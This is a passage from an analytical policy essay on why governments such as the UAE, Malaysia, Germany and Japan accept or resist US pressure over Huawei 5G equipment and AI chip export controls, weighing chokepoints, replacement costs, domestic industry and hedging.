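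Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, base their explanation on the structure of the world economy. Money, data and goods move through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information about others (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs suitable institutions at home, such as laws that let officials give orders to the companies that run the hub.

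Their cases were financial messaging and the internet, but their argument also applies to chips. Fishman, writing in Foreign Affairs, argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and cites Nvidia's dominance in AI chips as an example. No American company is similarly dominant in 5G equipment, where buyers can choose between Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Governments are therefore likely to give way to US pressure more often on AI chips than on 5G.

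That is what happened in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. It also fits the report in Takshashila Institution's *Adaptive Tech Strategies and the US-China Tech Rivalry* (2025) that Huawei had sought export deals for its Ascend AI chips "with little success". Even Britain's reversal on 5G partly fits, because Washington used its control over chip technology to damage Huawei as a supplier.

Chipmaking equipment is a harder case because the most important hub, ASML, is in the Netherlands. Farrell and Newman wrote that the United States and its allies could use financial messaging against others "so long as they agree", and the same condition applies here. Partial agreement is likely because ASML and the American chip industry depend on each other.

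Chokepoints do not explain why India and Costa Rica excluded Huawei, since neither did so to keep its supply of American chips. They may also explain less over time. Farrell and Newman argue that America is no longer the only country with chokepoints (*The Weaponized World Economy*, summarised in Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*). China, for example, refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Fishman. If Huawei becomes able to export large numbers of good AI chips, Gulf and Asian governments should become harder to persuade.

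### Costs and companies at home

Replacing Huawei telephone equipment is expensive, but a country with few Huawei AI chips can reject them at almost no cost. This suggests that countries with a lot of Huawei equipment will resist restrictions on 5G even if they cooperate on chips. In Germany, Chinese equipment made up an estimated 65% of Deutsche Telekom's 4G network, 55% of Vodafone's and 50% of Telefónica's, according to Krolikowski and Hall. Deutsche Telekom estimated in 2020 that replacing its Huawei equipment would take five years and cost €3 billion. Vodafone estimated that removing Huawei equipment from its core network alone would cost €200 million. In Japan, by contrast, SoftBank was the only big operator with Huawei equipment in its 4G base stations.

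The difference helps explain why Japan acted quickly and why Germany began with the core. Replacement would cost far more in Africa, where Huawei built an estimated 70% of 4G networks, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). But replacement cost cannot explain why Malaysia and Vietnam chose to add Chinese suppliers after they had started building 5G without them.

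Governments might also have been protecting their own companies. This explanation fits chipmaking equipment well, since the Dutch and Japanese governments still allowed much of the servicing business that their companies wanted to keep. It fits 5G less well. ECIPE's *5G and National Security*, published after Australia restricted Chinese vendors in 2018, pointed out that the countries imposing such restrictions had no domestic suppliers to protect. Sweden, which imposed its ban later, did have a domestic supplier, Ericsson, but Ericsson lobbied against the ban. NEC and Fujitsu gained business from Japan's exclusion of Huawei, but they had been minor suppliers beforehand and SoftBank lost money, so protecting them was probably not the main motive.

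### Hedging between two powers

Scholars of Southeast Asia often describe these mixed responses as hedging. Kuik (2025), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, distinguishes hedging from balancing, in which a state opposes a rising power, and bandwagoning, in which it sides with that power. A state that hedges keeps useful ties with both sides in case either proves unreliable. We would therefore expect it to give each power something and to prefer measures it can reverse.

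In April 2025, for example, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told the visiting Chinese president that Malaysia stood "with the Chinese government", according to 9DASHLINE's *Southeast Asia deepens hedging amid Trump 2.0 turbulence*. Three months later his government introduced the export permit that Washington wanted, while also cooperating closely with the United States on security.

Almost any mixture of decisions fits hedging, so hedging does not explain why Malaysia gave Washington the chip permit and China the 5G contract instead of the other way round. The chokepoint argument does, because Malaysia's data centres depended on Nvidia while its telephone companies could choose among several suppliers.

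*Alignment Statecraft and Alignment Dilemma* (Maquieira Alonzo, Cai and Leei, 2025) compares mobile antennas and data centres in Brazil, Chile and Mexico. It finds that governments hedged openly only where a great power had used coercion. Elsewhere, any hedging was passive or hidden, though the paper notes that an outsider often cannot tell a hidden strategy from no strategy at all. Brazil now needs American licences for AI chips, which will soon test this argument. If it is right, Brazil is likely to begin taking an explicit position on Chinese data-centre technology.

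The cases suggest that American control over a product best explains which requests governments accept, and that replacement costs and exporters' interests limit how fully they comply. Fear of China explains some refusals to use Huawei that Washington could not have forced, especially India's. None of these factors explains Costa Rica's decision very well, which seems to have depended heavily on one president and a recent cyberattack.

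### Is selective agreement only a stage?

Some observers think governments will not be able to keep choosing issue by issue. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, writes that American and Chinese pressure may force Southeast Asian countries to pick sides. China Focus' *The Alliance Tax* describes American efforts on chips in Asia as closer to "coercive alignment" than to coalition-building. Krolikowski and Hall argue more generally that allies could once keep security ties with Washington separate from trade with Beijing, but that technology is now part of both. On this view, a chip permit or a 5G restriction is an early step towards joining the American side.

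Some evidence supports this. Germany is considering tighter rules for the antennas it used to leave alone. G42 first gave up Chinese suppliers and may now have to become an American company to keep its access to chips. Malaysia moved within a day to steer its data centres away from companies on the Entity List, although its promise to cooperate on such matters is not in force.

However, agreement on one issue has not always led to agreement on others. Malaysia and Vietnam have let Chinese vendors into 5G while tightening their export controls. The UAE has not removed Huawei from its telephone networks in the five years since the fighter-jet talks, even as it became a closer American partner. Expert opinion also varied by issue. In a survey from around 2020, CSIS asked specialists in allied and partner countries to rate their views from 1 (full separation from China) to 10 (deeper integration).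 They averaged 4.4 on advanced technology but 6.3 on trade in general.

General alignment is also hard to define when American policy keeps changing. A government that copied the American limits on H200 sales to China in 2025 would have been stricter than the United States once Washington relaxed them.

The best test of whether a government is generally aligned with the United States is whether it accepts American requests without a reward or threat. The UAE would pass if it ordered its telephone companies to remove Huawei without getting more chips or weapons in return. A Dutch ban on servicing without the threat of the MATCH Act would also suggest alignment, as would Malaysia ratifying the trade agreement while its tariff was already lower than the one it had negotiated. If G42 went back to Chinese suppliers after losing its chip exemption, that would suggest it had dropped them in exchange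 for access to chips.

Membership of rival groupings will also help show whether a government is moving into the American camp or hedging. In July 2026 the World AI Conference in China recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. A government moving into the American camp would probably stay out of it, while one that was hedging could join both it and Pax Silica. For now, selective agreement is the better description, given the reversals in Malaysia and Vietnam. But most of the chip measures in the table date from 2025 or later, so governments have had little time to show whether they would keep them if the rewards stopped.
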